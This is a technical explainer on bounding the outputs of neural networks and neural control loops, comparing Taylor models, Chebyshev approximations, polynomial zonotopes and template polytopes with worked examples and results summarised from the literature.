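A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) terms, because each possible term corresponds to a row of k stars and n bars. The number of stars before the first bar is the power of the first variable, the number between the first and second bars is the power of the second, and so on. The number after the last bar is how far the term's degree falls below k. The row has n + k places, and choosing k of them for the stars determines the term.

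| Variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 210 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | about 16 billion |

Each neuron has a polynomial of this size. According to Neumaier, storage is proportional to the number of terms, and work is proportional to the number of terms times the number of arithmetic operations. Both can be much smaller if most coefficients are zero. Degree 4 is manageable for the quadrotor's 12 variables. The last row is for a 28 by 28 pixel image in which every pixel can change independently, and even degree 2 then takes a lot of storage and computation.

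*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a degree-2 Taylor expansion of the whole network at once, with an error bound that is cubic in the width of the input box. Halving the width therefore cuts the error bound to roughly an eighth, which suits verifiers that split the input set.

### The limit set by complex singularities

Taylor models work best on small sets. Neumaier recommends them for complicated functions whose inputs vary by up to a few percent, and warns that they can be worse than plain interval arithmetic over wide boxes. *Polynomial Inclusion Functions* notes that the usual remedy is to raise the degree or cut the box into pieces. However, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that a higher degree makes the enclosure worse on a wide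 enough set.

A Taylor series converges only inside a disc in the complex plane that contains no singularity, a point where the function becomes infinite or is otherwise not differentiable. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero when e⁻ˣ = −1, and the solutions closest to 0 are x = ±πi. Its Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only for |x| < π.

The interval [−4, 4] extends beyond the disc of convergence. The Taylor coefficients shrink, but the powers of 4 grow faster, so at the ends of the interval the terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have absolute values 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. The degree-10 polynomial has a maximum error of 3.46 on this interval, although the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1.

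A Chebyshev polynomial approximation matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends. At degree 10, its largest error on [−4, 4] is only 0.00044. It converges whenever the singularities lie outside some ellipse around the interval with its foci at the two ends. Such an ellipse can be as thin as necessary, so any singularity off the interval leaves room for one. If the interval has half-width w and the nearest singularity lies at distance d directly above its centre, each extra degree reduces the error by a factor of roughly

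d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

For d = π and w = 4, this factor is 2.06. It gets closer to 1 as the interval widens, so wider intervals need a higher degree, but a high enough degree always works.

The errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4] are as follows:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1,600,000 | 0.010 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

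Bernstein polynomials also converge on the whole interval, but doubling the degree only about halves their error. Neumaier mentioned in 2002 that Chebyshev expansions might be orders of magnitude more accurate than Taylor expansions.

Xie and Alanwar prove that, at high degree N, a Taylor polynomial can meet a required accuracy tol over a half-width of at most about d·tol^(1/N), which is always below d. For the sigmoid with a tolerance of one in a million, they measured a half-width of 1.42 at degree 16 and about 2.1 at degree 32. The Chebyshev version passed π near degree 20 and reached about 5.1 at degree 32.

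The limit is strictest where a controller switches between modes. Smooth controllers often blend two modes with a gate σ(x/τ), which switches more sharply as τ shrinks. The gate's nearest singularities are at ±πτi, so their distance from the centre m of an interval is √(m² + π²τ²). This distance is smallest at m = 0, where the gate changes from one mode to the other. For a tanh gate, π/2 replaces π.

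### Changing only the polynomial

To measure the effect in practice, Xie and Alanwar ran the same verifier twice, changing only the polynomial that replaces each activation. The verifier represented sets as polynomial zonotopes (see the next section) instead of Taylor models. For each polynomial, it computed several valid error bounds and kept the smallest.

The next table compares the Chebyshev and Taylor versions at degree 4 on control loops and other dynamical systems. The ratio is the width of the largest initial set that the Chebyshev version could follow to the end, divided by the same width for the Taylor version.

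| System | Nonlinear function | Chebyshev/Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| TORA (a cart steadied by a rotating mass) | sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with gated damping | σ(x/τ) | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control | tanh network | 1.05 |
| Orbit under gravity | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials only | 1.00 |

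These gains are much smaller than the differences for a single sigmoid. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the remainder, which their verifier encloses in a box again at every step. The wrapping effect eventually makes both enclosures too wide to be useful, even where sampled trajectories settle down. Xie and Alanwar suggest storing the remainder in rotated coordinates with a QR factorisation, as Verisig 2.0 does in its preconditioning, but they have not tried it.

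Even a small gain can determine whether a specification is proved. The specification for the two damped oscillators required both state variables to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 for 100 steps and to end between −0.5 and 0.5. From one initial set for each system, the Taylor version returned "unknown" because its enclosure blew up, at step 17 for one system and step 21 for the other. The Chebyshev version proved the specification for both. Both versions succeeded from smaller initial sets.

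On three published benchmarks, TORA, cruise control and another standard problem, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. On TORA with the sigmoid controller, the results differed only when the initial set was more than 46 times its published width. At 82 times, the Taylor version failed, and raising its degree from 4 to 8 did not help. The Chebyshev version still worked at 100 times, the largest size tested.

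The size of Chebyshev polynomials' advantage also depends on how tightly the verifier bounds the Taylor error. In the first round of experiments, the Taylor error bounds for the gates were 9 to 30 times the true error, and the ratios were 1.33 to 1.38. Better bounds reduced the ratios to 1.09 to 1.22, so part of the apparent advantage came from the loose Taylor error bounds.

The final Taylor version is a strong baseline. On the pendulum in the nonlinear regime, it handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as JuliaReach's Taylor-model tool could. However, JuliaReach covers the continuous motion, while Xie and Alanwar's proofs cover only a discrete-time model. Xie and Alanwar also add a margin for rounding errors without having analysed every operation.

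An alternative is to split the initial set. For the oscillator with rational damping, the Taylor version needed two pieces to cover a set that the Chebyshev version handled in one. The Taylor version therefore took three runs instead of one, because it failed on the whole set before running on each piece. On larger sets the Chebyshev version also had to split, and the Taylor version needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many runs as the Chebyshev version. These tests split only along the widest dimension, which keeps the number of pieces low.

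For classifiers, splitting the input box can help more than switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials. Xie and Alanwar trained tanh networks to separate points on three spiral arms and measured the share of the input plane where the verifier could not prove that the label stays constant nearby. On a network with three hidden layers, when each coordinate could change by up to 0.12, the share was 24.7% for Taylor and 23.6% for Chebyshev. Splitting each box once reduced the Taylor share to 22.1% but took twice the computation. The choice of polynomial mattered more for deeper networks and larger changes. With six hidden layers and changes of up to 0.18, the share was 58% for Taylor and 52% for Chebyshev.

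On single layers of 16 tanh neurons, the difference in width depended on how far each neuron's input could move from its centre. The Taylor enclosure was 2% wider when the inputs could move by 0.5, but 13 times as wide at 4 and 46 times as wide at 6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. Many tools clip each neuron's output to its exact range, which hides much of the difference in a single layer. Xie and Alanwar turned clipping off because it discards the dependence between neurons.

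Another test used an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers. Only the overall brightness and contrast of the image could change, so each polynomial had two variables and at most 15 terms at degree 4. When only the contrast changed, by up to 30%, the Chebyshev version proved that the label stays the same for 58 of 60 digits, compared with 52 for the Taylor version and none for interval arithmetic.

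For softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, Xie and Alanwar combined polynomial approximations of simpler functions. In one example, the decision stays the same as long as every score changes by less than 0.75. They proved this for changes up to 0.614 with Chebyshev approximations of degree 1, but needed degree 8 to reach 0.612 with Taylor approximations. With interval arithmetic, they reached 0.456.

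In some cases, replacing the Taylor polynomial with a different one helps little or not at all. If the system's equations are polynomials, there is nothing to approximate, and 280 pairs of runs gave results identical to the last bit. Sine, cosine and the exponential function have no singularities, so their Taylor series converge everywhere, and in theory the gain in width is at most a factor of 1.74 at degree 4. The gravity law's singularity is on the real line, outside any interval the verifier can use, so its Taylor series always converges on those intervals too. ReLU has a corner instead of a nearby singularity. The two versions tied on a ReLU controller, and on separate ReLU layers the ratio fell to between 0.85 and 0.89, in favour of Taylor.

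## What does a polynomial zonotope add?

A polynomial zonotope represents the outputs with a polynomial in shared factors, so it can be curved like a Taylor model. Like a zonotope, it stores each approximation error as a generator instead of putting all the errors in a box. Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013, and Kochdumper and Althoff later developed the sparse version that current tools use.

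### Dependent and independent generators

A sparse polynomial zonotope has a centre c, two lists of generators and a matrix E of exponents:

{ c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ ⋯ α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼkⱼ, where each αₖ and βⱼ lies between −1 and 1 }

A product of powers of the factors αₖ scales each dependent generator gᵢ, and column i of E lists the exponents. Each independent generator kⱼ has a factor βⱼ that appears nowhere else. Without the products and powers, the set would be an ordinary zonotope.

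Kochdumper and Althoff give this example in the plane:

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

Its exponent matrix has one row per factor and one column per dependent generator:

| | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| α₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The set can be drawn by first leaving out β₁ and fixing α₁. As α₂ runs from −1 to 1, it traces a line segment centred at (4 + 2α₁, 4). For α₁ = −1 the segment is horizontal, from (1, 4) to (3, 4). For α₁ = 0 it runs from (3, 2) to (5, 6), and for α₁ = 1 from (3, 0) to (9, 8). As α₁ increases, the segment turns, lengthens and sweeps out a fan. The upper edge of the fan rises, levels off near (5, 6) and rises again, leaving a dent that no convex set could follow. Including β₁ widens the fan by 1 to the left and right.

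"Sparse" means the verifier stores only the products that occur. The 2013 version reserved a generator for every product up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that makes 30,045,015 generators, even if nearly all are zero.

An affine map changes the centre and the generators but not the exponents, and the result is exact. Each dependent factor has an identifying number, so a verifier that adds two sets sharing a factor can combine the matching terms, as it does for ordinary zonotopes.

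### Converting a Taylor model

A polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the set described by any Taylor model. To convert the model, the verifier rescales each input to a factor between −1 and 1, expands the polynomial, and turns every term into a dependent generator. It then adds the midpoint of the remainder to the centre and uses half the remainder's width in each coordinate as an independent generator along that axis.

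For the small network, the degree-2 Taylor model was

y₁ = x₁ + ¼(x₁² + x₂²) + ½ ± ½

y₂ = x₂ + ½x₁x₂ ± ½

The inputs already lie between −1 and 1, so they need no rescaling. The centre is (½, 0). The dependent generators are (1, 0) for x₁, (0, 1) for x₂, (¼, 0) for x₁², (¼, 0) for x₂² and (0, ½) for x₁x₂. The independent generators are (½, 0) and (0, ½).

The reverse conversion can lose information. Independent generators may point in any direction, whereas a Taylor model has to put them in an axis-aligned box. Polynomial zonotopes also include every bounded polytope. The image of the small network, for example, is exactly

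y₁ = 1 + α₁, y₂ = α₂ + α₁α₂

because y₁ runs from 0 to 2 and y₂ = α₂y₁ runs from −y₁ to y₁.

A polynomial zonotope generally cannot match the output set of a sigmoid network exactly. Xie and Alanwar point out that a polynomial zonotope is the image of a box under a polynomial map, so a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe it. No such list can describe the curve (x, σ(x)) over an interval, because the sigmoid contains an exponential. A polynomial zonotope of any degree can only approximate this curve.

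### One layer, step by step

Kochdumper and colleagues push a polynomial zonotope through a network one layer at a time. For each neuron, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the set of possible inputs t from the weights and the bias.
2. It finds bounds l and u on t.
3. It chooses a quadratic g(t) that is close to the activation function on [l, u].
4. It applies g to the input set.
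5. It bounds the difference between the activation function and g on [l, u].
6. It shifts the result by the midpoint of this error and adds an independent generator for half its width.

Stable ReLU neurons skip the approximation.

For an unstable ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues derive g from three conditions: g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u. The first two make l a double root, so g(t) = a(t − l)² for some number a. The third gives a = u/(u − l)², and therefore

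g(t) = u(t − l)²/(u − l)²

At the corner, t = 0, the error ReLU(t) − g(t) is −g(0) = −ul²/(u − l)². If |l| ≥ u, this is the lowest value of the error, and the highest is 0. The error interval is then |l|/(|l| + u) times as wide as that of the best parallelogram. This ratio is ½ when l = −u and close to 1 when |l| is much larger than u.

If u > |l|, the quadratic also falls below the ReLU for some positive t, by up to (u + l)²/(4u). Once u exceeds about 4.4|l|, the quadratic's error is wider than the parallelogram's. For l = −1 and u = 10, the widths are 2.1 and 0.9 respectively. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest computing several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error.

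For sigmoid and tanh, they fit g by least squares to ten evenly spaced samples, which usually gave tighter images than a Taylor expansion around the midpoint. To bound the error, they sample it on a grid fine enough that the error changes by at most 0.001 between neighbouring points, then widen the sampled range by 0.001 at each end. For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], this takes roughly 800 samples.

### What happens to the generators

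Squaring a set multiplies every term by every other. Products of dependent factors stay exact, because the verifier only has to add their exponents. Products that involve an independent factor become new independent factors, which is sound because they also lie between −1 and 1. For example,

(α + β)² = α² + 2αβ + β²

becomes α² + 2β′ + ½ + ½β″. The original expression is never negative, but the new one can fall to −2, because β′ and β″ no longer depend on α or on each other. Keeping these products exact would require more dependent factors, and Kochdumper and colleagues avoid this to save computation.

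Applying a quadratic to a set with h dependent generators keeps the h old terms and adds h squares and h(h − 1)/2 products. Two generators become 5 after one layer, 20 after two and 230 after three. But many of these terms contain the same powers of the factors, so the verifier can add their generators together. With two factors, merging after every layer leaves at most 5, 14 and 44 generators, the number of different products up to degrees 2, 4 and 8.

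The number of independent generators also grows. Suppose a network has two inputs and 50 unstable neurons in each layer. The first layer adds 50 independent generators. In the second layer, their products with each other and with the five dependent generators bring the total to 1,625. A verifier can keep the number down with order reduction, or with linear approximations in the later layers, which add only one generator per neuron.

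### Why verifiers estimate the bounds

The second step of the algorithm needs the range of every neuron's input. For an ordinary zonotope, the support function formula gives this range exactly. For a polynomial zonotope, Kochdumper and colleagues estimate it by letting each product of factors vary independently between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 if all its exponents are even.

In the fan-shaped example, the sum of the two coordinates is

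8 + β₁ + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂

The sum's true minimum is 2, at α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1 and β₁ = −1. The estimate is 8 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 4 = −2, which is too low to prove that the sum is always positive.

An efficient exact method for all cases is unlikely. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard even if every term is a product of two different factors. The proof assigns a factor αᵢ to each vertex i of a graph and a term ½αᵢαⱼ to each edge between vertices i and j. The sum of these terms reaches its minimum at some point where every factor is −1 or 1, and these values sort the vertices into two groups. An edge inside a group contributes ½ and an edge between the groups contributes −½. The minimum therefore gives the smallest number of edges that must be deleted so that all remaining edges run between two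 groups, and finding that number is known to be NP-hard.

The same construction shows how bad the estimate can be. If the graph has an even number n of vertices and an edge between every pair, the true minimum is −n/4, but the estimate is −n(n − 1)/4, which is n − 1 times as far from zero.

When an estimate is poor, tools normally halve the range of one factor and estimate both pieces again. Huang, Luo and colleagues warn that this can increase the error. For example, the estimated range of α² is [0, 1], which is exact. For the half with positive α, the tool substitutes α = (1 + α′)/2 and gets ¼ + ½α′ + ¼α′², whose estimated range is [−¼, 1]. The other half has the same estimate, so splitting lowers the bound from 0 to −¼ on both pieces. On one polynomial zonotope from a reachability problem, the CORA toolbox's result was still far from the true boundary after an hour of splitting. Huang,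 Luo and colleagues proved that the pieces do converge to the true set if the splitting satisfies certain fairness conditions.

### The small network again

In the small network, both ReLU inputs run from −2 to 2, so the quadratic is (t + 2)²/8 and its error lies in [−0.5, 0]. The outputs are

y₁ = ½ + x₁ + ¼x₁² + ¼x₂² + ¼β₁ + ¼β₂

y₂ = x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ¼β₁ − ¼β₂

The degree-2 Taylor model used the same quadratic, so only the error terms differ. Keeping them as a diamond instead of a box reduces the area from about 10.5 to 8.5.

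| Enclosure | Range of y₁ | Area | Largest y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 4] | 16 | 2 |
| Zonotope with slope ½ | [−1, 3] | 14 | 2 |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | [−0.75, 2.5] | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.75, 2.5] | 8.5 | 1 |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 3] | 7 | 0 |
| Exact image | [0, 2] | 4 | 0 |

The triangle relaxation has a smaller area than the polynomial zonotope because the image is convex, so the polynomial zonotope gains nothing from being able to bend. The triangle relaxation also keeps the exact lower bounds h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, while the band around the quadratic dips half a unit below zero. Even the slope-0 zonotope, with area 8, is slightly smaller than the polynomial zonotope. A polynomial zonotope can represent the image exactly, so all of its excess area here is propagation error.

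A better quadratic reduces this error. On [−2, 2], t²/4 + t/2 + ⅛ has the smallest maximum error of any quadratic, ⅛. It cuts the area to about 6.7, just below that of the triangle relaxation. Least squares with ten samples also does well on this interval, with an error interval less than 0.3 wide. But Kochdumper and colleagues found that their closed-form quadratic usually gave tighter images of ReLU networks than least squares did. Errors in one layer affect the next, so minimizing each neuron's error need not give the smallest image.

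The last column of the table gives the true maximum over each set. For the polynomial zonotope it is 1, which is just enough to prove that y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1. But the quick estimate is 2.5. Splitting both input ranges in half lowers it to 1.375, and further splits bring it closer to 1 without ever reaching it, so this method never proves the claim. With the better quadratic, the true maximum is 0.5. The quick estimate starts higher, at 3, but splitting each input range into quarters lowers it enough to prove the claim.

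### When the image bends

Curved sets have a clear advantage when the image is not convex. The pairs (t, ReLU(t)) for t between −2 and 2 form a bent line with no area, but every convex set that contains them has an area of at least 2. The band around the better quadratic is 4 wide and ¼ high, so its area is 1. Polynomials of higher degree can make the band as thin as necessary. Pairs like these matter in a control loop, where each state has to stay paired with the command computed from it.

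Kochdumper and colleagues drew the enclosures for three random networks, one each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Each network had two inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and two outputs. Zonotopes and star sets covered the dents in the output set, while polynomial zonotopes followed them. Taylor models, which were run only on the sigmoid and tanh networks, followed the dents less closely than polynomial zonotopes did. They attribute this to the boxed remainder and to the Taylor expansion, which was usually less accurate than the least-squares quadratic. The comparison consists of pictures without measured areas, so it doesn't show how large the differences typically are.

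They also tested ACAS Xu networks, using quadratics in the first two hidden layers and linear approximations in the other four. When a proof failed, their tool split the input set and tried again. The table gives the seconds each tool needed for five pairs of a network and a property, all on the same machine:

| Network, property | Polynomial zonotopes | nnenum | CROWN | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
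| 1.9, 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.37 | 0.66 | failed |
| 2.3, 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.57 | failed |
| 3.5, 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.61 | failed |
| 4.5, 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 5.6, 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.66 | failed |

Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest of all 14 tools in the full comparison on one problem, but nnenum was two to six times as fast on the other four. This test provides little evidence about the value of curvature, because an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so splitting works well, and even linear approximations are accurate on small pieces. The control loops in the same paper, where splitting takes much more computation, are stronger evidence for polynomial zonotopes.

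### Raising the degree where it helps

Using quadratics in the first two layers and lines in the rest was a choice made by hand. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates this choice. The method starts with a linear approximation for every neuron. If the proof fails, it raises the degree in one layer and runs the network again, repeating until it finds a proof or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

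To choose the layer, the method multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change at that neuron affects the outputs. It then picks the layer where these products are largest overall. Ladner and Althoff compared this rule with five others, including choosing at random and using the error alone, on random sigmoid networks, counting affine and activation steps as separate layers. It gave the smallest enclosure in 46 of 50 cases on networks with eight or more layers, but in one of ten on networks with four. Using the error alone tended to raise degrees mostly in the early layers.

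The highest degree in a layer determines how many generators the layer produces, so when a few neurons need a higher degree, raising the others to match adds no further generators.

Raising the degree makes the set tighter but can loosen the quick estimate of its range, which is used to bound the neuron inputs. For example, α₁ − α₁α₂² lies between −1 and 1, but the estimate is [−2, 2]. In the first round, all approximations are linear, so the bounds are exact for the set the method has computed. The method keeps these bounds and intersects them with the new estimates in every later round. On deep networks, it was up to a thousand times as fast as a method that raised every degree each round and did not reuse bounds, and its results were tighter.

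High degrees remain hard to use in wide layers. Applying a polynomial of degree k to a set with h generators produces on the order of hᵏ terms. Ladner and Althoff allowed a million generators, so the set entering a layer could have about 1,000 generators for degree 2 but only 16 for degree 5, fewer than the 50 neurons in each layer. Order reduction this severe discards most of the dependence, and in some runs it made the enclosure grow enormously.

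They also tested the method on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. They took ten images that linear approximations could verify when each pixel changed by up to 0.012, and raised this limit until linear approximations failed. The new limits they list range from 0.0125 to 0.0257. Refinement still found a proof at the new limits, in 48 seconds on average. The test shows that refinement can prove cases just beyond the reach of linear approximations, but not how much larger the pixel changes could be before refinement fails too.

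In a quadrotor control loop, linear approximations alone made the computed set grow extremely large after a few steps. Raising the approximation's degree once, in the first activation layer, was enough for a proof.

### Merging similar powers

A tight polynomial zonotope is useful only if the verifier can check it against the property. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) simplifies the set before this step, using the fact that similar powers have similar values between −1 and 1. For example, x and x³ differ by at most 0.385 there, and x³ and x⁵ by at most 0.186.

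Their example is

(2, 2) + α₁α₂⁴(1, 2) + α₁α₂²(−1, 3)

In the first coordinate, the two terms nearly cancel, and the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. The quick estimate treats them as independent and returns [0, 4]. But α₂⁴ and α₂² differ by at most ¼, so α₂² can replace α₂⁴ if an error generator of ¼(1, 2) covers the difference. The two generators then have the same powers and can be added:

(2, 2) + α₁α₂²(0, 5) + β(0.25, 0.5)

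The estimate for the first coordinate is now exact. The range in the second coordinate grows slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5]. So the new set is a little larger, but its estimated bounds are much tighter overall.

To apply this to a whole set, Ladner and Althoff build a graph with a node for each dependent generator. An edge connects two generators if their exponents differ for only one factor and the powers of that factor are similar enough, for instance both even or both odd. The method then merges connected generators, starting with the edges that have the smallest errors. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of generators, whereas splitting can produce exponentially many pieces.

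They tried the method on an MNIST image that ordinary zonotopes could not verify:

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 0.05 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.16 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope, output set split | 23.22 s | verified |
| Polynomial zonotope, exponents relaxed | 0.27 s | verified |

The second and third rows show that the set was already tight enough and only the quick estimate was too loose. This is a single image, but a broader test on random networks supports the same conclusion. For ReLU networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, relaxation reduced the estimated output box to 0.0004 of its original volume. In ten dimensions, that means each side became a little less than half as long on average. Recursive splitting gave a box about half as wide as relaxation did on these networks, but relaxation did better than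 splitting on sigmoid networks of the same size.

### Uncertain weights, graphs and modes

Because products of polynomials are again polynomials, the same arithmetic works when the network's weights are uncertain. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verify networks built as analog circuits, whose weights vary slightly from chip to chip. They model each weight as a cubic polynomial in the two transistor properties that account for most of the variation, plus a small term for everything else.

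The weights of a layer then form a set of matrices whose entries share the same factors, so the set represents how a change in the transistors moves every weight at once. Intervals would let each weight vary separately. Multiplying the uncertain weights by an uncertain input produces products of factors, which dependent generators can store exactly but an ordinary zonotope cannot.

The usual way to check such a circuit is to simulate many random variations. For a convolutional MNIST network, 1,000 simulations took 84,409 seconds, nearly a day, while computing the enclosure took 3.37 seconds. Fitting the weight model took another 12 minutes, but this is needed only once per circuit design. The enclosures contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. They missed some because the model limits each transistor property to three standard deviations, so a proof doesn't cover chips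 outside that range.

Without variation, the convolutional network classified 93% of the test images correctly. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could prove the correct label for 81% of them for variation within one standard deviation, 64% within two and 28% within three.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) extends polynomial zonotopes to networks that process graphs, where both the data at each node and the graph's structure may be uncertain. In *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) add the binary factors of hybrid zonotopes, so one set can consist of several curved pieces. They designed this representation for systems that switch between modes, where the reachable states can separate into pieces that no single polynomial fits well.

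## Which directions should a rotated box or polytope use?

A polytope can't bend to follow the image as a polynomial zonotope can, but its flat sides may face any way we like. To build one, a verifier chooses template directions c₁, …, c_m. For each direction it computes a number dᵢ that is at least as large as cᵢ·y for every output y. The enclosure is

{ y : cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m }

In n dimensions, an axis-aligned box uses 2n directions, two along each coordinate axis. A rotated box also uses 2n directions, in opposite pairs along n perpendicular lines. A general polytope may use any number of directions at any angles.

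The polytope is sound for any choice of directions, as long as each dᵢ is a valid bound for its own direction, because every output then satisfies every inequality. The verifier can therefore take the directions from a few simulated runs, or even from a random number generator. Bad directions only make the polytope larger than necessary or leave it unbounded.

The choice matters most in a control loop, because an open-loop property such as y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 supplies its own direction.

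### What each direction costs

Each direction poses its own optimisation problem, because the verifier has to bound cᵢ·f(x) over all inputs x. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, solve it by branch and bound. Their tool first computes a Lipschitz constant L for the direction, which limits how much cᵢ·f can change per unit of distance between two inputs. In an input box with centre m and diagonal D, no point is further than D/2 from m, so for every x in the box

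cᵢ·f(x) ≤ cᵢ·f(m) + LD/2

The tool picks the boxes with the loosest bounds, splits each along its longest edge, and discards any box that cannot contain the maximum. It stops when the remaining bound is within a tolerance ε of the best value it has found.

In the small network, y₁ changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. At the centre of the input square, (0, 0), y₁ is 0, and the corners are √2 away, so the first upper bound on y₁ is 2√2, or about 2.83. Cutting the square into 4, 16 and 64 equal squares lowers the bound to 2.41, 2.21 and 2.10. The true maximum is 2, so each round of cutting halves the excess.

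Using more directions makes the set smaller but increases computation time in proportion. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, observed both effects on a system with two state variables, using polytopes with 4, 8 and 35 sides. For a circle, the gain shrinks quickly. The tightest enclosing polygon with 4 evenly spaced sides has an area 27% larger than the circle's, compared with 5.5% for 8 sides and 0.3% for 35.

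Covering all directions evenly works only in low dimensions. A common compromise is to use the coordinate axes plus the diagonals, which are sums and differences of two coordinates. This gives 2n² directions in n dimensions, or 8 in the plane and 288 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They may all fit the image poorly, and Everett and colleagues note that better facet directions could have tightened their sets.

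Many tools use the coordinate axes. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, state their theorem for directions chosen by the user, but their algorithm uses the axes. Their optimisation only minimises each bound within a relaxation, for fixed directions, so their claim that the result is the smallest-volume polytope around the reachable set is too strong.

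But coordinate directions had an advantage in their application, a platoon of vehicles. Each direction involves one vehicle, whose next state depends only on its own state and that of the vehicle in front, so the algorithm can handle the vehicles separately. For five vehicles, this took 21 seconds, while treating the platoon as a single system took more than 11 hours and gave the same bounds.

### Principal component analysis

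Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which sample points vary most and least. Stursberg and Krogh (2003), in *Efficient Representation and Computation of Reachable Sets for Hybrid Systems*, used it to orient boxes around the states of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate the system from several starting points and collect the resulting points.
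2. Subtract the mean of the points from each of them.
3. Compute the covariance matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of the centred coordinates j and k.
4. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance. The next has the greatest variance among all directions perpendicular to it, and so on.
5. Compute certified bounds on the image along each eigenvector, in both directions.

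The samples affect only the orientation of the box, while the last step guarantees that the box contains the image.

Take the thin set of all points a(1, 1) + 0.1b(1, −1), with a and b between −1 and 1. Its corners are (1.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and the two opposite points. If these four corners are the samples, their mean is zero and their covariance matrix is

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.01 | 0.99 |
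| y | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.02. The set is 2√2 long in the first direction and 0.2√2 wide in the second, so the PCA box has area 0.8 and matches the set exactly. The axis-aligned box runs from −1.1 to 1.1 in both coordinates and has area 4.84, about six times as much.

A rotated box fits a thin set tightly only if its orientation is accurate. If the only samples were (1.1, 0.9) and (−1.1, −0.9), PCA would tilt the box by 5.7 degrees and double its area to 1.6.

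The PCA box can be larger than the axis-aligned one. In *Modeling and analysis of hybrid systems*, Ábrahám (2010) applies PCA to the eight points (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 3), and finds the eigenvalues 18/7 and 8/7. The eigenvectors are (2, 1) and (1, −2), and the box along them has area 13.2. The axis-aligned box is 4 by 3, so its area is 12.

### Passing a rotated box to the next step

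In a control loop, the rotated box becomes the next input set. Entesari and colleagues write each state as x = Ry, where the columns of R are the PCA directions and y lies in an ordinary box. They multiply the system matrix and the network's first weight matrix by R, so branch and bound can split the box of y values as before.

For the next step, the tool runs PCA on the states simulated for that step, which gives a new matrix R′. The tool then bounds the next state along each column of R′, over all y in the current box. Any next state equals R′y′ for exactly one y′, whose entries are the state's values along the new directions. These values lie between the computed bounds, so the new box contains every next state.

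The simulated runs also speed up the search, because the largest value among them is a good starting value for the maximum.

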